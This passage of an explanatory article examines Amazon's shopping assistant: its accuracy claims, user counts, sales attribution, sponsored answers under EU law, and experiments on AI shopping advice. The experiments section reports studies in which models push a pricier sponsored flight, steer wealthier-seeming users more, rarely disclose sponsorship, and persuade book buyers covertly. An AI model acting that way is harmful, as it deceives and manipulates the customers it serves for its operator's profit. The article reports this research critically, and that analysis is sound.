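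In its reply to Reuters, Amazon said that "draft, outdated documents often paint an incomplete picture" and that a brainstorming document doesn't necessarily reflect its current plans. Slashdot's *Amazon's Plan to Index the World's Online Shopping Data* (2026) reproduces this statement, which contains no accuracy figure. According to Le Recul, Amazon also called the usage figures in the document largely outdated and said its own data showed an accuracy of about 97% worldwide. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, also gives the 97% figure as part of the reply.

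The employees and the company could both be right. Amazon said in 2025 that the assistant had helped customers billions of times. If that means at least two billion answers, an error rate of 3% would still mean 60 million wrong ones. The assistant may also have improved since the employees wrote the document, or the employees may have been thinking of compatibility questions, which are harder than most.

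### What 97% could measure

Amazon doesn't appear to have published how it calculated the figure. The figure's meaning depends on which questions Amazon includes, who judges the answers, and what counts as an error.

Overall accuracy can depend heavily on the mix of questions. Suppose four out of five questions are easy, such as where a parcel is, and the assistant answers 99% of these correctly. The rest are hard, such as which filter fits an old vacuum cleaner, and it answers 89% of these correctly. Overall accuracy is then 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 89% = 97%. But people probably need an assistant most for the hard questions, and it would get about one in nine of those wrong.

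A worldwide average is also a poor guide to accuracy in any one country. In an invented example, if French customers asked 3% of all questions and the assistant were right 90% of the time in France and 97.2% elsewhere, the worldwide figure would still round to 97%. The French version could therefore have more than three times the error rate of the others without changing Amazon's rounded figure.

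Amazon could have asked any of several judges to mark the answers:

- **Customers** can click a thumbs up or down. But if they can't detect the errors, as the employees wrote, they will approve many wrong answers.
- **Trained reviewers** can check facts against other sources. This is slow, so they can mark only a sample.
- **Another language model** can mark millions of answers cheaply. It may accept the same plausible mistakes that the assistant makes.

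Reviewers and models also need a source to check answers against. If they use only the product page, they will mark an answer as correct when it repeats a seller's mistake. For example, a jacket's listing may say that it is machine washable when the label inside says dry clean only. An assistant that repeats this has summarised the page accurately, but a customer who follows its answer could ruin the jacket.

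Omissions are even harder to count. The employees complained of answers that were wrong "or incomplete", but a measure of accuracy may cover only false statements. For example, if a customer asks whether a memory card works in a particular camera, the assistant might correctly say yes without mentioning that the card is too slow for recording video. A reviewer checking only for false statements would not count this as an error.

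An accuracy rate can also mislead if it leaves out questions the assistant doesn't answer. If 100 customers each ask one question, and the assistant declines 20 and gets 78 of the other 80 right, 97.5% of its answers are correct, but it has helped only 78 customers. Harvey and colleagues avoided this problem in their audit of Rufus by counting unsure answers separately from incorrect ones.

### Errors over a whole conversation

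People often ask an assistant more than one question before buying something. If each answer has a 97% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that five answers are all right is 0.97⁵, or about 86%, which leaves about a 14% chance of at least one error. The table compares this with the result for the 89% accuracy assumed above for hard questions.

| Number of answers | At least one error, at 97% accuracy | At least one error, at 89% accuracy |
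|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 11% |
| 5 | 14% | 44% |
| 10 | 26% | 69% |
| 20 | 46% | 90% |

If the assistant answers 97% of questions correctly, a customer who asks 23 questions over the Christmas season is slightly more likely than not to get at least one wrong answer.

However, errors in a single conversation are unlikely to be independent. If the assistant identifies the wrong model of vacuum cleaner, its answers about the filter, the bag and the hose may all be wrong too. Fewer conversations then contain an error, but those that do tend to contain more. If the five answers in a conversation were always all right or all wrong, 97% accuracy would mean that only 3% of conversations contained an error. The true figure is very probably between 3% and 14%.

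An average accuracy figure also counts all errors equally, although a wrong answer about whether a toy is safe for a two-year-old could do far more harm than one about the colour of a lamp.

Le Recul notes that Amazon's terms for Alexa on Amazon.fr don't guarantee 97% accuracy or any other level. Software companies commonly include such a clause, so it isn't a sign that the assistant is unusually bad. EU law gives French customers some protection by generally letting them withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, so they can return the wrong filter if they notice in time. This doesn't help someone who passed up a suitable product because of bad advice.

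### Four hundred million users

Amazon says more than 400 million people used the assistant in a year, Constantin reported at the end of October 2026. Amazon's total for the calendar year 2025 was over 300 million. AiSeek, citing Modern Retail, says the 400 million figure covers the previous 12 months, and also gives a figure of 350 million at the end of July 2026.

If those figures are right, the yearly total grew by about 14% in three months. That is fast, but the period includes the months after Amazon added the assistant to its American search bar, so some people may have become users without looking for an assistant. The total also includes many months when the product was still called Rufus.

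Amazon doesn't appear to have explained what someone has to do to count as a user. A count of everyone who used the assistant at least once in 12 months might include someone who asks it for advice every week, someone who once asked it where a parcel was, and someone who opened it by accident and closed it again. It might even include people who only read an AI summary above their search results, depending on whether Amazon regards the summaries as part of the assistant.

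A yearly total is therefore a weak measure of popularity. The number of people who use the assistant in a typical week, or the share of first-time users who return within a month, would better separate people who find it useful from people who have merely come across it.

Even if only one in ten of the 400 million people relied on the assistant for a purchase, it would still have influenced 40 million customers, so small errors or biases in its advice could affect a lot of money.

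No figure for France appears to be public. Amazon's total covers 12 months that ended before Alexa pour vos Achats launched, so any French customers it includes were using Rufus. Estimating a French number from Amazon's share of sales in France would be little better than guessing, because Rufus's functions and time on the market varied by country.

### Ten billion dollars in extra sales

Fortune (2025) reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors he expected Rufus to generate more than $10 billion a year in "incremental" sales, meaning sales that Amazon wouldn't have made without the chatbot. Amazon also said that customers who use Rufus while shopping are 60% more likely to complete a purchase than those who don't.

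The $10 billion is small compared with the rest of Amazon's business. In the third quarter of 2025 the company had revenue of $180.2 billion, $33 billion of it from cloud computing. That leaves about $147 billion, or $589 billion over a year at the same rate, so $10 billion would be about 1.7% of it. The true share may be smaller, because Amazon's revenue includes only its fees when another business sells through its marketplace, while the $10 billion estimate may include the full price of the goods.

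The sum comes to about $33 for each of the 300 million people who used Rufus in 2025, or roughly one extra purchase per user per year. That is a plausible amount for a shopping assistant to add, but the estimate depends on how Amazon decided which sales were extra.

Companies often use an attribution window, a fixed period after an event during which they credit the event with any purchase. With a seven-day window, if a customer asks the assistant on Monday about a late parcel and buys nappies on Thursday, the nappies would count as a sale for the assistant, even if the customer buys them every Thursday. A longer window includes more of the purchases that the assistant caused, such as a washing machine bought after several days' thought, but also more purchases that customers would have made anyway.

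Subtracting what customers would have bought anyway solves this problem only if Amazon can estimate those purchases accurately. The simplest method, comparing users of the assistant with everyone else, can produce a very inaccurate estimate.

### How keen shoppers can produce the gap

People choose whether to use the assistant, and those who are about to buy something have more reason to ask it a question. Suppose 1,000 people visit the store and the assistant has no effect on any of them. Of these, 310 are ready to buy and 690 are just browsing. Half of those ready to buy do so, as do a tenth of the browsers.

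| | Ready to buy | Just browsing | Purchases | Share who buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people who use the assistant | 110 | 90 | 55 + 9 = 64 | 32% |
| 800 people who don't | 200 | 600 | 100 + 60 = 160 | 20% |

Users of the assistant are 60% more likely to buy than other visitors (32% against 20%), the same gap that Amazon reports, but the assistant has caused no purchases. The gap exists only because more than half of its users were ready to buy, compared with a quarter of the other visitors.

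If the 200 users had bought at the same rate as everyone else, they would have made 40 purchases. They made 64, so an analyst who trusted the comparison would also credit the assistant with 24 extra purchases, none of which it caused.

A gap in how much people spend can arise in the same way. Suppose customers place €30 orders for items such as dog treats and €150 orders for items such as coffee machines, and tend to ask the assistant for advice before the larger orders. If half of users' orders are large, compared with a quarter of other customers' orders, users spend an average of €90 per order and other customers spend €60. Users then spend 50% more per order because people ask for advice more often when buying expensive items.

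Amazon could improve the comparison by matching each user with a similar customer who didn't use the assistant, for example someone who bought as much last year and viewed the same number of pages that day. This would remove part of the difference. But two customers with the same history can still differ in how badly they need a product that day, such as a new kettle, and Amazon has no record of that need.

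The assistant probably increases sales to some extent, because it makes reordering easier and answers questions that would otherwise stop people from buying. But the 60% figure doesn't measure how large that effect is, and the $10 billion estimate is only as reliable as Amazon's method for excluding purchases that would have happened anyway.

### What a randomized test would add

In a randomized test, Amazon would choose at random which customers see the assistant. If the groups were large enough, both would have about the same share of shoppers who were ready to buy, so a difference in purchases could be attributed to the assistant.

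Amazon would have to compare everyone in the two groups, including people who had the assistant but never opened it. If it compared only the assistant's users with the group that had no access, the keen shoppers would distort the result again. In the example above, 224 of the 1,000 visitors buy something. If the assistant has no effect, a second group of 1,000 without it should also include about 224 buyers, and the apparent gain of 24 disappears.

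Such a test needs many participants if the effect is small. If the assistant raised the number of buyers from 224 to 230 per 1,000, Amazon would need about 76,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, because chance alone would often produce a difference of that size between two groups of 1,000. Amazon has hundreds of millions of customers, so it could easily run a test that large. Large online companies routinely run such tests, so Amazon very probably has results for the assistant, but it doesn't appear to have published any.

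Amazon could also use the same test to compare how many products people return, how much they pay for similar goods and how satisfied they are a month later, which matter more to customers than to investors. An extra sale may be a useful purchase that the customer would otherwise have missed, or an impulse buy that goes unused. A short test could also count a sale as extra when the customer would have bought the same thing from Amazon a month later anyway.

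Outside researchers can't easily run this test on Amazon's assistant, because customers can't switch it off to form a comparison group. Researchers can test their own shopping assistants, but that measures the effect of a different product.

The published sales figures also predate the merged assistant. Jassy gave the $10 billion estimate in autumn 2025, when French customers had only Rufus. French shoppers could react differently to a tool that recommends only Amazon's offers and that most of them have barely tried.

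### Advertising inside the assistant

Amazon can also earn money when brands pay to appear in the assistant's answers. In 2024 it told American advertisers that their sponsored products in search results could also appear in Rufus, and that Rufus might write text to go with them. In November 2025 it presented sponsored prompts, which are suggested questions about an advertised product that the assistant answers when a shopper taps them.

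These ads appear among the assistant's own words, unlike a banner at the top of a page. A customer who asks for a quiet vacuum cleaner might get three suggestions, one of them marked "Sponsored". The label shows that a brand paid for the position, but it is less clear whether it also covers the sentence underneath, where the assistant says this model is especially quiet. A customer could reasonably read that sentence as advice.

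A sponsored prompt raises a similar problem at an earlier stage, because a brand can pay for a question that has a favourable answer instead of paying for the answer itself. For example, the manufacturer of a quiet vacuum cleaner that breaks easily would benefit from the question "How quiet is this vacuum cleaner?" The answer may be accurate and still not mention that the machine breaks easily, which is what the customer most needed to know.

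It is unclear whether such ads run in Alexa pour vos Achats. Amazon.fr already shows sponsored products in its search results, so adding them to the assistant would probably be technically simple. French customers can look for the word "Sponsorisé" beside a suggestion, but not seeing it in one conversation wouldn't prove that Amazon shows no ads in others.

If Amazon introduces ads, the Digital Services Act would require more than a small label. Under Article 26, a platform must make clear, when it shows someone an ad, that it is an ad, on whose behalf it is shown and who paid for it, if that is someone else. The platform must also explain the main reasons it showed that person the ad. In a chat, customers would need to be able to tell paid suggestions from the assistant's own choices as they read.

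The same article bans ads based on profiling with sensitive data, such as health data, even if the customer consents. Amazon therefore couldn't profile someone as diabetic from an order for a blood sugar meter and use that to choose an ad in the chat. But it doesn't need profiling to show an ad for test strips to a customer who has just asked about them, because it can choose the ad from the question alone.

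Very large platforms must keep a public archive of the ads they show in the EU, with each ad's content, the advertiser and the number of people it reached in each country. An ad stays in the archive for a year after it was last shown. Journalists could use the archive to see which brands advertise to French customers, but the law doesn't require the platform to record whether an ad appeared in a chat or in ordinary search results.

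## Experiments on AI shopping advice

Most controlled experiments on AI shopping advice use shops and chatbots that the researchers built themselves. No published experiment of this kind appears to have tested Alexa pour vos Achats.

Besides the dialect audit, the closest study of the assistant's predecessor is *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), in which people and language models simulating customers used Rufus. The simulated customers completed their tasks but chose different products from the people. When shopping for pleasure and free to buy nothing, they still put something in the cart in 76 of 80 sessions. They also praised Rufus more uniformly than people did. Testing the French assistant with simulated customers would therefore probably overstate how much real customers like it.

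### How position, price and badges affect the choice

When an AI system picks the first product on a real shop's page, it may be because of the product's position or because of the low price and good reviews that put it there. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) separated these causes by having Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose products in a mock shop where position, price, ratings and badges were randomly varied.

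Suppose a computer puts the same lamp at the top of the page 1,000 times and at the bottom 1,000 times, in random order. The lamp's quality is the same in both groups, and its competitors have about the same prices and badges on average. If the model buys the lamp 200 times from the top and 50 times from the bottom, position must explain nearly all of the difference. Because the computer varies the other features independently, the same choices also show the effect of each one.

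Each model made nearly 4,000 choices. The researchers then estimated a weight for every feature, which determines how much that feature multiplies a product's odds of being chosen. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge, a recommendation from the shop, had a weight of 1.06, so it multiplied the odds by e^1.06, or about 2.89. For a product with a 10% chance of being chosen (odds of 1 to 9), the badge would raise that chance to 24.3% (odds of 2.89 to 9).

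| Change to a product chosen 10% of the time | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The models' choices also depended heavily on a product's position on the page. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was at the bottom right and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce this effect. Telling them to prioritise price as well made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge.

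All three models date from 2025. Allouah and colleagues found that a model update can drastically change which products sell, so these percentages very probably don't hold for newer models. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) suggests that a product's displayed information may matter more than its place on the page, and that the position bias depends on the agent's configuration.

The badge result is the most relevant to Amazon, which awards badges in its own store. If its assistant's models respond the same way, a badge could raise a product's sales in the chat without any change to the product. The position result is harder to apply, because Amazon's software prepares the product lists that its models read, and nobody outside Amazon knows whether it shuffles them to cancel out the bias.

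*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which customers' agents negotiated with sellers' agents. The customers' agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time. The study used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no retest on newer models appears to be public. The finding matters little for Alexa pour vos Achats, since it searches a catalogue and doesn't wait for competing sellers to make offers.

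### What a sales phrase is worth

To test the effect of a listing's wording, which sellers can change, Allouah and colleagues had a second AI system rewrite one product's description in the mock shop without inventing any features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model did the buying. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but a few raised the share by more than 20 points.

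In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how individual sentences affect a model's product choices, expressing the effect as a price difference. They showed the model two products with the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications, and added a sentence to one of them, such as "Recommended by audio experts." They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26% above the other's, to find the premium at which the model chose it only half the time. They call this premium the sentence's price-equivalent.

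Let S(g) be the share of trials in which the model chooses the product when it costs a fraction g more than the other. The price-equivalent is the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ ½. For example, if the model chooses the product 60% of the time at a 12% premium and 40% of the time at an 18% premium, a straight line between these points crosses 50% at 15%. On a €100 pair of headphones, the sentence is therefore worth €15.

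The experiments comprised 113,472 trials with seven models, with headphones and coffee machines as the products. At equal prices, six of the additions each won at least 95% of the choices, so they looked about equally strong, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

Preferring a product because its listing says 10,000 customers chose it can be reasonable, since that is useful information if it is true. But the models would also pay considerably more for a product whose listing read "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" than for one whose listing read "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", although both sentences describe the same return rate.

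The researchers alternated which product came first, because the models tended to favour the first option. A model that always chose the first product would then pick each one half the time, so it would look undecided even though it was ignoring the price.

Many sellers on Amazon.fr write their own listings, so the same phrases could influence the French assistant. The tested models included Claude Sonnet and one of Amazon's Nova models, both from families that Amazon named in its 2025 description of Rufus. But the researchers ran the full set of tests only on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The models received only two product descriptions, whereas Amazon has sales and return records that it could use to check a seller's claims.

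### When the operator earns more from one product

The models in the mock shop slightly avoided sponsored products, but nobody had asked them to promote any. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the company running an assistant does ask. Their assistant helped people book flights, and its instructions suggested favouring certain airlines that paid the company a commission. It had to recommend either a cheap flight from another airline or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

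Eighteen of 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

The models also treated users differently according to how wealthy they seemed. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users whose requests suggested a privileged background and to 48.6% of those who seemed disadvantaged. A shop with years of a customer's orders would have much more evidence of their wealth than one message provides.

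In a separate test, GPT-5.1 failed 89% of the time to mention that a recommendation was sponsored, and Claude Opus 4.5 failed 98% of the time. A model that often does not promote the more expensive product may therefore still fail to disclose the sponsorship when it does promote it.

This experiment is the most similar to an assistant run by the shop itself, because the company that writes the instructions also profits from the sale. But it shows how models respond to one instruction, and there is no public evidence that Amazon gives its assistant a similar one. The conflict of interest is also stronger than in many of Amazon's sales, because Amazon earns money whichever of two kettles a customer buys and has to handle the return if the customer regrets the choice.

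Asking for a table may protect users from bias towards sponsored products. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) used twelve models to repeat four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations. When the user added a request for a table, roughly 20 words long, the bias disappeared in every model, except when the sponsored product was harmful. French customers can try this by asking the assistant for a side-by-side comparison with prices, though it won't help if the assistant leaves out the cheapest suitable product.

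### How many people follow the advice

A biased recommendation affects customers only if they follow it. According to ProMarket, a shopping assistant such as Rufus combines search and advice in a single answer, so shoppers can no longer easily decide how much weight to give each source.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American eBook readers each choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, using either a search page or a chatbot. Each chatbot user got one of five models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. The researchers randomly made a fifth of the displayed books "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time.

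| What participants used | Participants | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 402 | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 403 | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 404 | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 400 | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 403 | 40.7% | 9.5% |

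The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22.3% of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot and 14.6% of those who used the subtle one reported any bias.

Switching from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself. The large increase came from instructing the chatbot to persuade. The chatbots rarely invented facts about the sponsored books, but they described them at greater length and more often added caveats about the other books. These caveats predicted people's choices better than praise for the sponsored books did, although the researchers didn't vary the two separately.

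Afterwards, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots produced genuine conviction. But many participants probably didn't care much which book they got, which could also explain the result. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet most people in every group preferred the dollar. People are easier to steer in such a choice than when they are spending €600 of their own money on a washing machine.

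After the researchers revealed which books they had sponsored, the share of participants who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the three groups with persuasive chatbots. It fell by 1.2 points in the search group, which could be due to chance.

The second row of the table best matches an Amazon assistant that merely shows sponsored products first, and it gives little cause for alarm. The third row would apply only if Amazon instructed the assistant to persuade customers to buy those products. The effect could then be smaller than in the experiment, because Amazon's customers can read reviews and compare products elsewhere, which the participants had agreed not to do. It could also be larger, because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, whereas Amazon could promote products that suit the customer.

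### Whether labels help

In the book experiment, the share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels (55.5%) than without them (61.2%). The difference wasn't statistically significant, but labels may still have an effect. Based on the published margins of error, the true change could plausibly be anything from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about one. The two groups also took part at least two weeks apart, which makes the comparison less reliable than one within a single study.

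Even at the favourable end of that range, nearly half of the participants would have chosen a sponsored book, more than twice as many as with the search page. The labels barely changed how the chatbot promoted the books.

Experiments outside shopping have had mixed results on whether disclosure reduces a chatbot's influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested several warning banners above a flattering chatbot on 2,610 people. The banners changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), with about 1,500 participants, found that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade made it less persuasive. About a fifth of the people who saw that disclosure failed to recall it correctly at the end of the survey.

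A notice such as "this assistant is trying to sell you this product" might work better than the single word "Sponsorisé". Nobody appears to have tested such a notice on French shoppers, and shops have little incentive to display one voluntarily.

### Amazon's research on longer answers

Some questions require more than choosing between two products. In one example from Amazon's researchers, a dog has developed sensitive skin, possibly because of a shampoo its owner bought the previous month. The owner wants a gentle replacement under $30 and an explanation of which ingredients to avoid. The system has to find the old shampoo in the order history, look up its ingredients on the web and then search the catalogue for alternatives.

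Ferreira, Di Palo and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch Retail*, built a test with 50 questions, 80,000 products and 4.3 million orders. The products and shopping histories came from real data, but the customers' names and addresses were invented. In the simpler of two methods, a single agent alternated between reasoning and looking things up. In the longer one, a supervising agent split the question into parts, gave each to a separate research agent and combined their findings into a report. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.

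A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the answers from 1 to 10 on qualities such as breadth and personalisation. It also extracted the factual claims from each answer and checked them against the cited sources, giving each claim 1 point for full support, half a point for partial support and none otherwise. The table shows the results for the versions that could read summaries of whole web pages.

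| Measure | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 6.30 | 6.70 |
| Insight | 6.30 | 6.68 |
| Keeping to the budget and other conditions | 7.60 | 7.46 |
| Personalisation | 6.86 | 6.56 |
| Overall quality | 8.78 | 8.68 |
| Support from cited product pages | 84% | 76% |
| Support from cited web pages | 63% | 61% |
| Lookups per question | 7.9 | 15.5 |
| Text processed as input, in tokens | 228,000 | 592,000 |

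Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. The longer method covered more but needed about 2.6 times as many input tokens, and its answers were only slightly longer.

It also lost some details when agents passed findings to one another. In the shampoo example, one agent might find out which ingredient was in the old bottle while another searched for replacements without knowing to avoid it.

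With only 50 questions, many of the differences could be due to chance. The ranking also depended on the set-up. When the agents saw only short extracts from web pages, the longer method had better-supported claims and a higher overall score than the single agent. When the judge compared pairs of answers directly, it preferred the longer method even with full page summaries, contrary to the overall scores in the table. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) notes that language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers, which may explain part of that preference.

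The scores measure whether the answer seemed good and matched its sources, not whether the new shampoo would help the dog. Many shopping questions also have no single correct answer. In *Retrieval-augmented generation must move beyond factual grounding to represent diverse opinions*, Aduri (2026), who also worked on the shampoo study, argues that retrieval systems in general look for one right answer and neglect differences of opinion. If half of a mattress's buyers find it too firm, a customer needs to know that buyers disagree.

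Like Amazon's American assistant, the prototype uses past orders, the product catalogue and the web, so it is a better guide to what Amazon could build than an experiment with eBooks or flights. Amazon hasn't said that it uses the longer method in any version of the assistant, and the extra computing would be wasted on questions like whether a jacket is machine washable. The researchers left out electronics because those products change quickly, so the results provide little evidence about advice on the headphones and speakers that many people buy on Black Friday.
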